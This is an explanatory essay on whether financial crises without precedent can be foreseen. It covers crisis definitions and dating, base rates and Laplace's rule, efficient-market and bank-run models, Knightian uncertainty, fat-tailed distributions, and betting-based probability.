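# Whether financial crises can be foreseen when no comparable crisis has occurred

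## What counts as a crisis, a precedent and a forecast

A financial crisis is an episode in which many banks or other lenders fail, face runs or need rescue at once, so credit to the economy contracts. Such crises are rare in rich countries. *Financial crises*, a research survey by Sufi and Taylor (2021), reports that one in four peacetime recessions in advanced economies since 1870 came with a financial crisis. Six years after a crisis, output per person was still 5 to 6% below its earlier trend.

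The financial crisis most people now have in mind is that of 2008, when losses on American mortgages crippled lenders in the United States and Europe. *Predictable financial crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) points out that the three American officials who led the response have each at some time described such crises as largely unpredictable.

Some people hold that nobody can foresee a systemic failure that has no precedent. Others answer either that apparently new crises repeat old patterns, or that an observer can see the causes of a failure before any failure has happened. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "crisis", "precedent" and "foreseen" in different senses. Definitions can resolve the second kind of disagreement.

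### What separates a crisis from ordinary trouble

A crisis requires many lenders to be in trouble at the same time, and lending to be damaged as a result. Individual bank failures are common. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) report that 19% of the US national banks in existence between 1863 and 1934 failed during that period, as did 13% of the commercial banks in existence between 1935 and 2023.

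A panic (a widespread run on banks) is a separate kind of event. Hilt (2026), in *Financial Crises*, notes that the American panics of 1884, 1890 and 1914 may have ended before they did significant harm to the banking system. In Japan in the 1990s, deposit insurance protected the banks from panics, but heavy losses on loans from the 1980s boom still did substantial damage to the banking system.

*Crisis Risk and Risk Management* (Stulz, 2023) treats a crisis as a state in which the financial system has stopped doing its job. Defining a crisis by size alone, say as a fall in output with a historical probability below 1%, is incomplete in his view, because extreme outcomes would need no separate theory if they worked just like mild ones. He compares this to a car engine. Pressing the accelerator helps when the engine is merely running slowly, but does nothing when a key component has broken.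 The distinction matters for forecasting because relationships measured while the financial system is working may not hold once it has stopped.

### How historians date crises

Most lists of crises are narrative, meaning that a researcher reads histories, newspapers and official reports and judges whether the distress was bad enough to count. In *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, Laeven and Valencia (2026) use an explicit rule instead. A crisis requires significant distress in the banking system and significant intervention by the authorities. Intervention is significant if it includes at least three of six measures, among them deposit freezes, nationalisations and central-bank lending above 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities. Very severe losses are enough on their own. Laeven and Valencia count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and acknowledge that the thresholds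 rest on judgement.

Researchers differ in what they judge to be a crisis. Sufi and Taylor compared three standard lists for 17 advanced economies and found 69, 90 and 102 crises. The totals differ partly because the lists cover different years. Over the years they share, any two lists typically agree on 70 to 80% of crises, if dates up to two years apart count as a match.

Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, tried to date crises more objectively. Shareholders take a bank's losses before its creditors do, so a collapse in bank shares should reveal distress even without a bank run. The economists collected bank share prices and dividends for 46 countries back to 1870, many of them by hand from old newspapers. They counted an episode as a crisis if bank shares fell by at least 30% and many banks failed, or if there was a panic.

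Their method added 27 crises to the earlier lists and removed 53. One deletion was Germany in 1977, where an earlier list notes only that some savings institutions "faced problems". Baron and his co-authors found no unusual trouble in the newspapers of the time, and German bank shares had fallen by only 11.7%. Share prices alone cannot identify a crisis, though, because by Sufi and Taylor's count only about half of all bank-share crashes coincide with a crisis on the lists.

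The start date chosen for a crisis determines whether a warning counts as a forecast. American bank shares had lost 30% by February 2008, and the panic came in September. A warning made that April was a forecast if the crisis began with the panic, but a description of the present if it began with the fall in bank shares. Among the crises with panics that Baron and colleagues could time, the share crash came first in 74%. Across all of them, it preceded the panic by an average of seven and a half months.

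Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, failed in March 2023 after losing nearly a quarter of its deposits in one day. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, failed the same month and needed emergency loans worth about 20% of Swiss GDP. Laeven and Valencia count neither episode as a systemic crisis, partly because quick intervention stopped the trouble from spreading. A warning in 2022 that some banks were vulnerable to a very fast run would therefore count as a false alarm against their list, even though it described the mechanism correctly.

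### Four meanings of "foreseen"

The most demanding meaning of "forecast" is *naming the date* of a crisis. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, is usually cited for the claim that this is impossible. As Stulz reconstructs the argument, if investors learned for certain that the stock market would fall sharply on a particular day, they would sell now and it would fall now. This is a good argument against public, reliable, dated forecasts of crashes, but not against weaker kinds of forecast.

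A forecaster can instead *give a probability over a period*. Research on early warning uses "predictable" in this sense, meaning that a crisis is much more likely at some times than at others. Greenwood and his co-authors estimate that when business lending and share prices have both grown very fast, a country has a 45% chance of a crisis starting within three years. Stulz gives their figure for normal times as 7%. A single outcome cannot refute either number. To test the 45% estimate, one has to collect many forecasts of that kind and check whether crises followed about 45% of them.

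Greenwood and colleagues concede that a sceptic might not consider a crisis foreseen when its estimated probability is only 45%. They reply that crises cost so much that odds of this size justify acting early. This is a sound argument about what is worth doing, but it doesn't address what anyone can know.

A *conditional forecast* states what will happen if some trigger occurs, without claiming that the trigger will occur. An example is "If house prices fall by a fifth, these lenders will be insolvent." A stress test is a conditional forecast of the losses a bank or a whole financial system would suffer in a specified bad scenario. Such a forecast can be right without helping anyone judge whether a crisis is likely this year, and it remains untested if the trigger never occurs.

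Finally, an observer can *identify a weakness*, meaning a feature that would turn a moderate loss into a general failure, whatever the loss turns out to be. In *The Political Economy of Financial Crises*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2026) call financial instability "foreseeable" in roughly this sense, and trace it to political arrangements that keep producing fragile banks, such as restrictions on who may open a bank and subsidies for credit. This kind of foresight is the easiest to claim and to fake, because every banking system has weaknesses and a person who merely points at one will eventually be right about some crisis. The claim becomes informative when it specifies how much worse the weakness is than usual, or which institutions will fail because of it.

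Many disagreements about 2008 arise because people are answering different questions. Hank Paulson, the US Treasury secretary at the time, called crises "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity". He and Greenwood's team hardly disagree about timing, since a 45% chance of a crisis within three years doesn't specify a date. They do disagree about cause, because the team bases its forecasts on fast credit growth and soaring asset prices, which implies a view about where crises come from.

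### Comparing a new case with old ones

A precedent is an earlier event similar enough to the feared crisis that its frequency or course is evidence about that crisis. The difficulty is deciding how similar the two must be.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate its probability. For a crisis in a rich country today, the class might be all advanced economies since 1870, only those since 1946, or only those that had just been through a credit boom (several years in which lending grows unusually fast relative to the economy). No class is objectively correct. A wide class has many cases, but most of them resemble the new one poorly. Narrowing it leaves closer matches but fewer of them, and requiring a match on every feature leaves none. People who say that an event "had no precedent" have often defined the class that narrowly without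 noticing.

The *base rate* is how often the event occurred in the reference class. It depends heavily on the period counted. In Sufi and Taylor's figures for advanced economies, the chance that a recession with a financial crisis would begin in a given country in a given year was 6% from 1870 to 1913, 5% between the world wars, zero from 1946 to 1972 and 3% from 1973 to 2008. Over the whole peacetime period it was 4%. The choice of crisis list matters less, since the three lists for advanced economies give rates between 3.4% and 4.3% a year.

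The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk* from *uncertainty*, calling a situation uncertain when no numerical probability can be justified. Stulz uses a finer scheme from the risk-management literature. A risk is known if people can identify and quantify it in advance, unknown if they can identify it but cannot usefully quantify it, and unknowable if nobody could have predicted that it exists. Most of the debate about unprecedented crises concerns unknown risks, which someone has already described but whose frequency nobody knows. Treating these risks as unknowable is a mistake, because a person who can describe a failure can often say something about what would cause it.

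### New in one respect, old in another

A crisis can have precedents in some respects and not in others. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, called it "an old-fashioned run in new clothes". Greenwood and his co-authors list the remark among statements that crises are unpredictable, but it supports the opposite view at least as well.

Some features of the crisis were new. The run took place largely in markets such as asset-backed commercial paper (short-term notes secured on pools of loans), and the fall in house prices across the whole United States had no close post-war parallel. But the underlying arrangement was as old as banking. Institutions had borrowed money that lenders could withdraw at short notice and put it into assets they could not sell quickly at full price. Each lender who expects the others to withdraw does best to withdraw first. The institution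 then has to sell assets at a discount to repay them, and the losses can ruin it even if the assets would have covered all its debts in the long run. Baron and colleagues describe short-term debt as still the most important form of finance in modern systems, including the parts that take no deposits.

Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital could buy, is just as old. A firm with 100 in assets and 4 in capital is insolvent once its assets lose more than 4% of their value, whether those assets are railway bonds or mortgage securities.

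Hilt finds the same mixture over two centuries. Deposit insurance generally ended major panics among ordinary commercial banks in high-income countries, but panics later reappeared among holders of short-term claims that the insurance did not cover, such as foreign lenders and the creditors of shadow banks (firms that do much of what banks do but are not regulated as banks). The run on Silicon Valley Bank also fits. Its speed, helped by online withdrawals, was unprecedented, but about 90% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, as all deposits were in runs before deposit insurance.

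Any two events resemble each other in some respect, so one can find a precedent for anything. A resemblance deserves weight when the shared feature causes the damage, and more weight when someone identified that feature beforehand. Even then, it supports some kinds of foresight better than others. Knowing that a new instrument relies on short-term debt is enough to identify a weakness, and perhaps to make a conditional forecast, but not to estimate how often the instrument will fail.

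### The arithmetic of a record with no events

A forecaster whose only evidence is 60 years without a crisis would be wrong to put the probability of a crisis at zero, even on the most favourable assumptions.

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard answer in the eighteenth century. Assume that each year carries the same unknown probability $p$ of a crisis, independently of the other years, and that before looking at the record every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ years without an event, low values of $p$ have become more plausible than high ones, and the average over what remains is

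$$P(\text{crisis next year}) = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

For $n = 60$ this is 1/62, or 1.6%. The same reasoning gives the chance of at least one crisis in the next $m$ years:

$$P(\text{crisis within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After sixty years without a crisis, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 10/71, or about 14%, that at least one will occur in the next ten years.

Because the record contains no crises, the 1.6% depends in good part on the starting assumption. Treating every value of $p$ as equally plausible means expecting a crisis every other year before seeing any data, which nobody believes. Another common assumption, which puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1, gives 0.8%.

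The *rule of three* avoids the starting assumption by giving only an upper bound, not an estimate, of the annual probability. The bound is the highest probability that the record does not make implausible, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of 60 event-free years is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives $p$ of about 4.9%, and the shortcut $3/n$, with $n = 60$, gives 5%. This bound is not very reassuring, because a country facing the long-run rate of 4% a year would still get through 60 years without a crisis about one time in twelve.

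Both rules assume that future years come from the same process as past ones, which was not true of the post-war decades. The 14 advanced economies behind Sufi and Taylor's figures had no crises in the 27 years to the end of 1972. The rule of three then gives a ceiling of 0.8% a year for each country, based on 378 country-years without a crisis. The rate from 1973 to 2008 was 3%, nearly four times the ceiling.

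Part of the error comes from multiplying countries by years. Crises cluster (in one data set of 18 countries, 11 entered a crisis in 2008 alone), so 14 countries observed over the same period provide far fewer than 14 independent records. Counting only the 27 calendar years raises the ceiling to about 11%, comfortably above the later rate. But the process had also changed. Hilt describes the 1940s to the 1970s as a time of rigid financial regulation in which governments had a large hand in deciding who got credit. From the 1970s many countries dismantled those controls, and crises came back. The record from the quiet years showed how often banks failed together under the controls but gave little information about how often they would fail together without them, and another thirty quiet years under the same controls would not have helped.

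More elaborate models weaken the assumption without removing it. For instance, a model can let the probability of a crisis rise and fall with credit growth. Stulz points out that such a model still assumes a given state of the economy is as dangerous as it was in the past.

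## The case that such crises cannot be foreseen

People who think nobody can foresee an unprecedented crisis make three separate arguments. The first is that if investors could see a crash coming, they would sell, and the crash would already have happened. The second is that a run can start merely because people expect one. The third is that nobody has the evidence to justify a probability for such a crisis. Each argument rules out a different kind of forecast, and a good reply to one does not answer the other two.

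### A crash that everyone expects

Lucas (2009) wrote *In defence of the dismal science* in response to the complaint that economists had failed to forecast the crisis of 2008. He argued that economists will never have models that forecast sudden falls in asset prices, such as those that followed the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers that September. If a formula reliably gave a week's warning, investors would learn of it and prices would fall a week earlier.

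Lucas took his premise from Eugene Fama, a financial economist at the University of Chicago. Fama's *efficient-market hypothesis* holds that an asset's price reflects all the relevant information that is generally available. "Efficient" is misleading, because it refers only to information. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, points out that an efficient market can have runs, crashes and badly regulated banks, as long as nobody can predict the crashes. So most people's failure to foresee the 2008 crisis is not evidence against the hypothesis.

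Fama applies the same idea to bubbles. He defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable strong fall, and says nobody has found a reliable way to identify one. In WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013), a public-radio report, he complains that journalists find somebody who predicted the last crash and never check that person's other predictions. He would be convinced if Robert Shiller, the economist famous for predicting the dot-com and housing bubbles, could predict the next ten. Shiller thinks he probably could if he lived long enough. Fama is right to worry about luck. If 1,000 commentators each issue two warnings, and each warning has a 10% chance of coming true, about 100 commentators will be right the first time and about ten will be right both times.

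The argument from markets rules out a generally known date, but it does not rule out a generally known probability. Take a share that costs \$100 today. Everyone knows that it has a 10% chance of halving over the next year, and investors require an average return of 5%. The share must then rise to about \$111 if it doesn't halve, because

$$0.9 \times 111.1 + 0.1 \times 50 = 105.$$

On those terms, nobody gains on average by selling in advance, even though everyone knows the odds of a crash. If the odds of the price halving rose to 50%, the price would fall at once unless the possible gain rose to 60%. But it would not have to fall immediately by the full amount of the crash.

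Economists have studied a more general version of this example under the name *rational bubble*. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, writes the price of a share as $P_t = F_t + B_t$, where $F_t$ is the value of the dividends that investors expect and $B_t$ is the bubble. If investors require a return of $R$, the bubble has to satisfy

$$B_t = \frac{E_t[B_{t+1}]}{1+R},$$

which means that they pay for the bubble today only because they expect it to be worth more tomorrow. It may have some chance of bursting in every period. As long as it grows fast enough when it survives, the expected return stays constant and nobody can tell when the burst will come. Engsted's complaint is that Fama's main evidence, the absence of reliably predictable price falls, cannot exclude bubbles of this kind.

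Timothy Geithner, US Treasury secretary after the crisis, compared crises in his memoir to earthquakes, which "cannot be reliably predicted, so they cannot be reliably prevented" (quoted in Harvard Magazine). But the comparison supports the opposing case, because although seismologists can't name the day of an earthquake, they publish probabilities for particular faults over several decades, and engineers design buildings accordingly.

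The British economist John Kay accepts Lucas's point about dates but questions his claim that the exceptions researchers have found to the efficient-market hypothesis are too small to matter for forecasting the whole economy. Kay asks how anyone could know that before the next crisis. The lack of a general method for finding mispriced assets does not mean that prices are right.

Lucas's argument also depends on the people who see the danger being able to move the price, and often they can't. Engsted describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier in which well-informed investors knowingly hold overpriced assets for a while, because betting on a fall is difficult and none of them knows when the others will sell. Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel later found that many hedge funds had behaved this way in the late 1990s.

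Lucas argues from the efficient-market hypothesis that governments shouldn't rely on officials who can spot bubbles and burst them in time. "If these people exist, we will not be able to afford them," he writes. But officials would command such salaries only if they could predict the date of a crisis. A bank supervisor who knows only that the odds of a crisis have risen may have no profitable trade, but can still require banks to hold more capital. Lucas compares drastic early action to turning abruptly off the road because an oncoming car might swerve into your lane. Staying on the road makes sense if one car in ten million swerves but not if one in three does, so his comparison assumes that a crisis was unlikely.

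### What happened after large price rises

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested Fama's claim by his own standard. They quote his demand for a systematic method: "You have to be able to predict that there is some end to it." They searched the returns of 48 US industries between 1926 and 2014 for *run-ups*, in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. They used a further condition on five-year returns to exclude run-ups that were only recoveries from a slump. They counted a crash if the shares fell by 40% or more from a peak within the following two years.

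They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash. For comparison, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash in an average two-year period. They then repeated the search on shares outside the United States, where the average chance was 24%, and varied how large a rise counted as a run-up.

| Rise over two years (at least) | US run-ups | US run-ups that crashed | US return minus market return, next two years | Foreign run-ups | Foreign run-ups that crashed |
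|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

Crashes were much more common after larger rises, but Fama was still right about average returns, at least for rises of around 100%. Over the next two years, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return across all 40 was almost exactly zero, the same as the market's. The average return was worse after larger rises, but there were so few cases that the shortfall against the market could easily be chance.

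Even an investor who correctly identified the industries that would crash would have struggled to profit. In those 21 cases, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after the run-up first met the definition. Software shares met it in March 1999 and gained another 59% over the next eleven months. Health-care shares met it in April 1978 and were 70% higher two years later, without having crashed. Under these conditions, a crash can be more likely than not, and publicly known to be, without anyone having a safe way to profit from it.

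Other signals besides the price rise were also useful. Run-ups that ended in a crash tended to have rising volatility, more companies issuing new shares, prices that climbed faster towards the end and larger gains among young firms. Sales growth, the most obvious measure of whether an industry's new valuation was justified, did not help distinguish the US run-ups that crashed from those that didn't.

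These percentages are less reliable than they look. Four of the 40 American run-ups belong to the boom of the late 1920s and four to the dot-com boom, so the sample contains far fewer than 40 independent tests. The 80% in the last row comes from 15 cases. Even if those were independent, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Greenwood and his two co-authors acknowledge this problem and say that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A crash in an industry's shares is also not the same as a financial crisis. The dot-com crash cost shareholders a great deal without causing widespread bank failures in the United States. For financial crises, the relevant comparison is the rise from 7% to 45% that Greenwood reported with Hanson. This is also a forecast of probability over a period, and Lucas's argument doesn't apply to it.

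### Runs that start because people expect them

Even if Lucas is wrong and an economist can see everything about a bank's condition, the economist might still be unable to say whether the bank will fail, because that depends on what its depositors expect each other to do. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the classic model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983).

Imagine a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in \$1. The bank keeps \$20 in cash and lends out \$80. If it holds the loans for a year, they bring in \$88, and the bank promises \$1.05 to every depositor who waits until then. If it has to sell the loans early, it gets only half their face value, or \$40. Together with the \$20 in cash, that would repay at most 60 depositors today.

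If everyone is calm, a depositor who waits gets \$1.05, while one who withdraws gets \$1. The bank can pay those who wait, since at the end of the year it has \$108 and owes \$105.

Now suppose that 40 people withdraw. The bank pays 20 of them in cash and sells half its loans to pay the others. The remaining \$40 of loans will bring in \$44, or 73 cents for each of the 60 people who waited. A depositor who expects 40 withdrawals therefore does better to withdraw too. In this example, waiting becomes the worse choice once withdrawals reach 27. If everybody rushes to the bank, the first 60 get their dollar back and the last 40 get nothing, so a depositor who waits is certain to get nothing.

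Calm and panic are both equilibria, meaning that no depositor can do better by acting differently from the rest. The bank's accounts are the same in both cases, so an auditor with perfect information about the loans could say that a run would destroy the bank, but not whether a run would happen. Diamond and Dybvig suggested that anything all depositors notice, such as sunspots, might tip them from one outcome to the other.

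Bacchetta, Tille and van Wincoop, in *Self-Fulfilling Risk Panics*, describe a similar panic in markets without depositors. If a low price today makes tomorrow's price more uncertain, investors who start to fear uncertainty will sell, and the lower price then creates the uncertainty they feared. The paper offers this as an explanation of recent crises in which assets became much riskier without a dramatic change in the underlying economy.

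In *Predicting Self-Fulfilling Financial Crises*, Gandrud and Pepinsky (2015) model what an observer can learn about future crises from the fact that none has happened yet. Market participants in the model hold an asset and know their own "strength", or tolerance for risk, but not anyone else's. A crisis occurs when both sides sell, although each would have preferred to hold if the other had held. In Pepinsky's summary, the better economic conditions are now, the less we know about how likely a crisis is later.

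A plausible explanation is that calm is less informative when conditions are good. People who still haven't sold in terrible conditions are probably strong, but in excellent conditions weak holders would stay put too, so we learn little from the fact that they haven't sold. Pepinsky reports that a new data set on crises supports the prediction. He argues that regulators who want to reduce the danger should find out how well market participants could withstand bad shocks, for example through stress tests. On this view, forecasters in good times lack information about how strong market participants are, but they can collect some of it.

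### Whether runs come out of nowhere

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a sound bank can suffer a run for no reason. This doesn't imply that real runs happen that way. Beginning with a 1998 paper on currency attacks, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that the indeterminacy about whether a crisis occurs in such models can disappear if people have slightly different information.

Suppose each depositor has her own slightly inaccurate estimate of the bank's strength. If her estimate is terrible, she withdraws whatever the others do. If it is slightly better, she would wait if the others did, but she knows that many of them have probably seen a terrible estimate and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. A depositor with a slightly better estimate still can predict this, so she also withdraws. Similar reasoning works downwards from estimates so good that everyone stays. The two chains of reasoning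 meet at a single level of strength, below which depositors run and above which they stay.

A simplified version shows where that level lies. Let a depositor who withdraws get \$1 for certain, and let one who waits get $1 + r$ if the bank survives and nothing if it fails. The bank survives as long as the share of depositors who withdraw stays below $\theta$, which measures its strength. A depositor exactly on the borderline can't tell whether the others are more or less optimistic than she is, so she treats every share of withdrawals between 0 and 100% as equally likely. The probability that the bank survives is then just $\theta$, and she is indifferent when

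$$\theta(1+r) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta^* = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If depositors earn 25 cents for waiting, a run occurs whenever the bank could not survive withdrawals by 80% of them. If they earn 5 cents, the threshold is 95%. The bank in the earlier example is in trouble after 27 withdrawals, so by this reasoning it would face a run almost regardless of how good its loans were. Real banks in that position survive because their deposits are insured, or because most depositors aren't watching the bank.

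Beliefs still cause harm in this model, since a bank just below the threshold would have survived if everyone had stayed. But *Information Choice and Amplification of Financial Crises* (2016) says that in this family of models, weak fundamentals cause the self-fulfilling beliefs. A forecaster who can estimate how strong a bank is, and how uncertain that estimate is, can therefore give a probability of a run. The forecaster still can't predict the exact day, because near the threshold a tiny piece of bad news can determine whether a run happens.

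The result holds only if private information is precise enough compared with the information that everyone shares. If all depositors watch the same highly informative signal, such as a market price, each again knows roughly what the others know, and calm and panic may both be possible. Theory alone does not determine which model describes a given bank.

In *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988), Gary Gorton studied the United States between 1863 and 1914, when there was no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to banks in a panic. He found that panics followed bad economic news rather than occurring at random in good times and bad. He measured that news mainly by the debts of failed businesses, which depositors could read about and which tended to rise ahead of a recession. Panics occurred whenever this measure rose past a certain level, and only then.

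There were only seven panics, and Gorton identified the critical level from those same panics, so his rule wasn't a forecast anyone made at the time. The rule is still hard to reconcile with runs triggered by sunspots. In most of the crises that Baron, Verner and Xiong could time, bank shares had crashed before the panic began. Both findings suggest that panics usually start from losses that someone could have observed.

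The argument from runs does explain part of what happened in 2008. In *Why can't economists predict financial crises?*, Noahpinion quotes Ben Bernanke saying in 2015 that the Fed had known about high house prices and the problems in risky mortgages, but that no one had anticipated "the vulnerability of the financial system overall to a run, a panic". Someone who knows the losses but not which lenders rely on money that can be withdrawn overnight will badly underestimate a crisis. But an observer can learn whether a lender relies on such money from its balance sheet, without knowing what depositors are thinking.

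### When no probability can be justified

The replies so far have all relied on probabilities. The most general argument against foresight denies that anybody is entitled to them.

Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), explained why only some probability estimates can be based on observed frequencies. An insurer can group thousands of similar houses and count how many burn down. A businessman deciding whether to build a new kind of factory can't do this, because his situation is too unlike any other to belong to a group. He forms an opinion, and may form another about how far to trust the first, but he has no frequency on which to base either.

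John Maynard Keynes argued in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory* that some parts of an economy's future have no calculable probability. His examples included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper or the rate of interest in twenty years' time. On such matters, he wrote, "we simply do not know". Roulette, by contrast, was not uncertain in his sense, and the weather was only moderately so. People cope with this uncertainty, Keynes thought, by assuming that the present is a good guide to the future, that existing prices are based on a correct summing-up, and that the majority probably knows better than they do. These conventions hold up well until something disturbs them, and then they can collapse suddenly because they have so little basis. For Keynes, the lack of a probability therefore also helps explain why financial markets are unstable.

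Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 crisis, revived the argument with John Kay in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They cite a 2011 meeting at which President Obama asked his advisers whether Osama bin Laden was living in a certain compound in Pakistan. The advisers' estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. King and Kay think these numbers gave a false impression of precision, because bin Laden either was there or wasn't and no set of similar cases existed. They want decision-makers to ask "What is going on here?" instead, and to look for plans that would work tolerably well under several different answers.

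This is good advice, but the example doesn't show that the estimates were worthless. An adviser who said 95% was telling the president something different from one who said 40%, and the difference mattered for whether to send troops. The spread also showed how much the experts disagreed about the same evidence.

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, gives a more technical reason to distrust probabilities drawn from past data. He argues that large forecasting failures come mainly from sudden shifts in the process that generates the data, above all in the average around which a series moves. Suppose that 2% of mortgages default each year for several decades, and that the rate then jumps to 8% because lenders have stopped checking borrowers' incomes. A model fitted to the old data will keep forecasting a return to 2%, so its forecasts will be too low year after year until someone changes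 it.

In a 2014 paper, Hendry and Grayham Mizon distinguish this problem from ordinary bad luck. A person who knows that a die is fair can't predict the next roll but does know the odds. If somebody swaps it for a loaded die, those odds no longer apply, and the earlier rolls give no hint that the swap was coming. The return of banking crises after 1973 was a shift of this type.

Hendry's argument is very strong against forecasts that use only the past values of a series, but weaker against a forecaster who has other information. Governments removed the post-war controls openly, by passing laws, and lenders who stop checking incomes leave a record of loans made without documents. Someone who read the loan files might have learned what nobody could extract from the default rate.

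### The turkey and the black swan

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, gave these arguments their best-known image in *The Black Swan* (2007). He defines a black swan as an event that lies outside what people normally expect, has an extreme impact, and seems explicable and predictable once it has happened. The last part of the definition matters to historians of crises because people who know how a crisis ended can easily pick out the facts that pointed to that ending.

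Taleb's illustration is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the evidence that humans are kind to turkeys. Shortly before Thanksgiving, the farmer kills it. After 1,000 safe days, Laplace's rule, described above, would put the probability of disaster on the next day at 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Each additional day of feeding lowers the estimate without making the turkey safer, so the estimate is lowest just before the farmer kills it, when the danger is greatest.

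Taleb also points out that the slaughter doesn't surprise the butcher, so whether an event is a black swan depends on who is looking. The story is an argument against inferring safety from a run of good outcomes when you don't know what produced them, but it is a poor argument that nobody can foresee a crisis. Taleb has denied that the 2008 crisis was a black swan, arguing that the fragility of the banks was visible beforehand.

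### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 a hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs lost around 30% of its value in a week. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. A standard deviation measures the typical size of a fluctuation, so he was saying that prices had moved 25 times as far as they typically do in a day.

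*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008), by Kevin Dowd and three co-authors, calculates how often large daily losses should occur if returns follow the *normal distribution*, the bell curve in which large deviations quickly become very rare. A loss of 3 standard deviations should occur on about one trading day in 741, or every three years. A loss of 5 should occur once in nearly 14,000 years, and a loss of 7 once in about 3 billion years. A loss of 25 should occur once in roughly $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years, while the universe is only about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. Under this assumption, several such losses in one week would be effectively impossible.

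Dowd and his colleagues must be right that Goldman had a bad model and that bad luck had little to do with it. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that there was only a one-in-a-million chance that the true standard deviation was ten times the assumed one. If it was, the loss was a move of 2.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.6%. One such day would make this alternative overwhelmingly more credible than the original model.

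The episode is much better evidence that the normal distribution was the wrong one to use than that probability cannot describe markets, which people sometimes cite it to prove. Analysts had known for decades that the normal distribution understates extreme price movements.

### How much a fat tail hides

A common replacement for the normal distribution is a *power law*, under which the probability of a loss larger than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. Doubling $x$ divides this probability by $2^{\alpha}$, however large $x$ is.

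Suppose that a market falls by at least 3% on one trading day in 250, or about once a year. If large falls follow a power law with an exponent of 3, a 12% fall, which is four times as large, is $4^3 = 64$ times as rare and comes about once in 64 years. With an exponent of 4, it comes about once in $4^4 = 256$ years. Under a normal distribution with the same frequency of 3% falls, a 12% fall would come about once in $3 \times 10^{23}$ years.

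Finding out which exponent is correct takes a long record. Ten years of data contain about ten falls of 3% or more. Of these, about 1.25 should reach 6% if the exponent is 3, and about 0.6 if it is 4. The chance of seeing no falls that large is 29% if the exponent is 3 and 54% if it is 4, so an analyst who finds none has learned very little. An exponent estimated from the ten falls of 3% or more has a standard error of about 1, which is as large as the difference between the two exponents. Halving that error takes four times as many falls, or about 40 years of data, and separating 3 from 4 with reasonable confidence takes closer to 50. Large falls also come in clusters, so the record would have to be longer still.

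An analyst needs decades of data to estimate how likely extreme market moves are, but a market's participants, rules and instruments change over that time. This is the problem Hendry describes. A record short enough to cover only the present market contains too few extremes, while a longer one includes some from a market that no longer exists.

This is the best argument that probabilities of extreme events are unreliable, and it also indicates how unreliable they are. One exponent implies a 12% fall every 64 years and the other every 256, a difference of a factor of four. An error of that size is serious for someone pricing insurance, but it is far smaller than the normal distribution's error of more than twenty orders of magnitude, and a bank can reasonably prepare for such a fall at either frequency. The argument supports giving a range of probabilities where the evidence won't support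 a single number.

### Odds that people reveal by acting

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, rejected the idea that a probability must be based on a frequency. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey treated a person's willingness to act as showing the probability they give an event. De Finetti reached a similar view independently. Suppose a contract pays \$100 if a financial crisis begins within a year. Someone who would buy it at \$4 and sell it at anything above that is treating the probability as 4%, whatever they say about uncertainty. This leaves aside how much they mind risk and how badly they would need the money in a crisis.

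Ramsey and de Finetti also gave a reason why such odds should obey the ordinary rules of probability. A dealer who puts the chance of a crisis at 10% and the chance of no crisis at 80% will sell a \$100 contract on a crisis for \$10 and one on no crisis for \$80. A customer who buys both pays \$90 and collects \$100 whatever happens. The dealer can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her two probabilities add up to one.

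On this view, people who lend, regulate or insure cannot avoid having probabilities, because they have to act. Keynes had partly agreed in the 1937 article, where he remarked that practical people have to act and so behave as if they had properly calculated the odds. But he denied that the calculation had any scientific basis.

Ramsey's reply doesn't answer that denial, because Knight and Keynes were asking what evidence could justify one set of probabilities over another, and the betting argument only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. The customer with two contracts can't trap a dealer who puts the chance of a crisis at 1% and the chance of no crisis at 99%, or one who puts them at 40% and 60%. At most one of these dealers has the right odds, and the betting argument can't be used to decide which.

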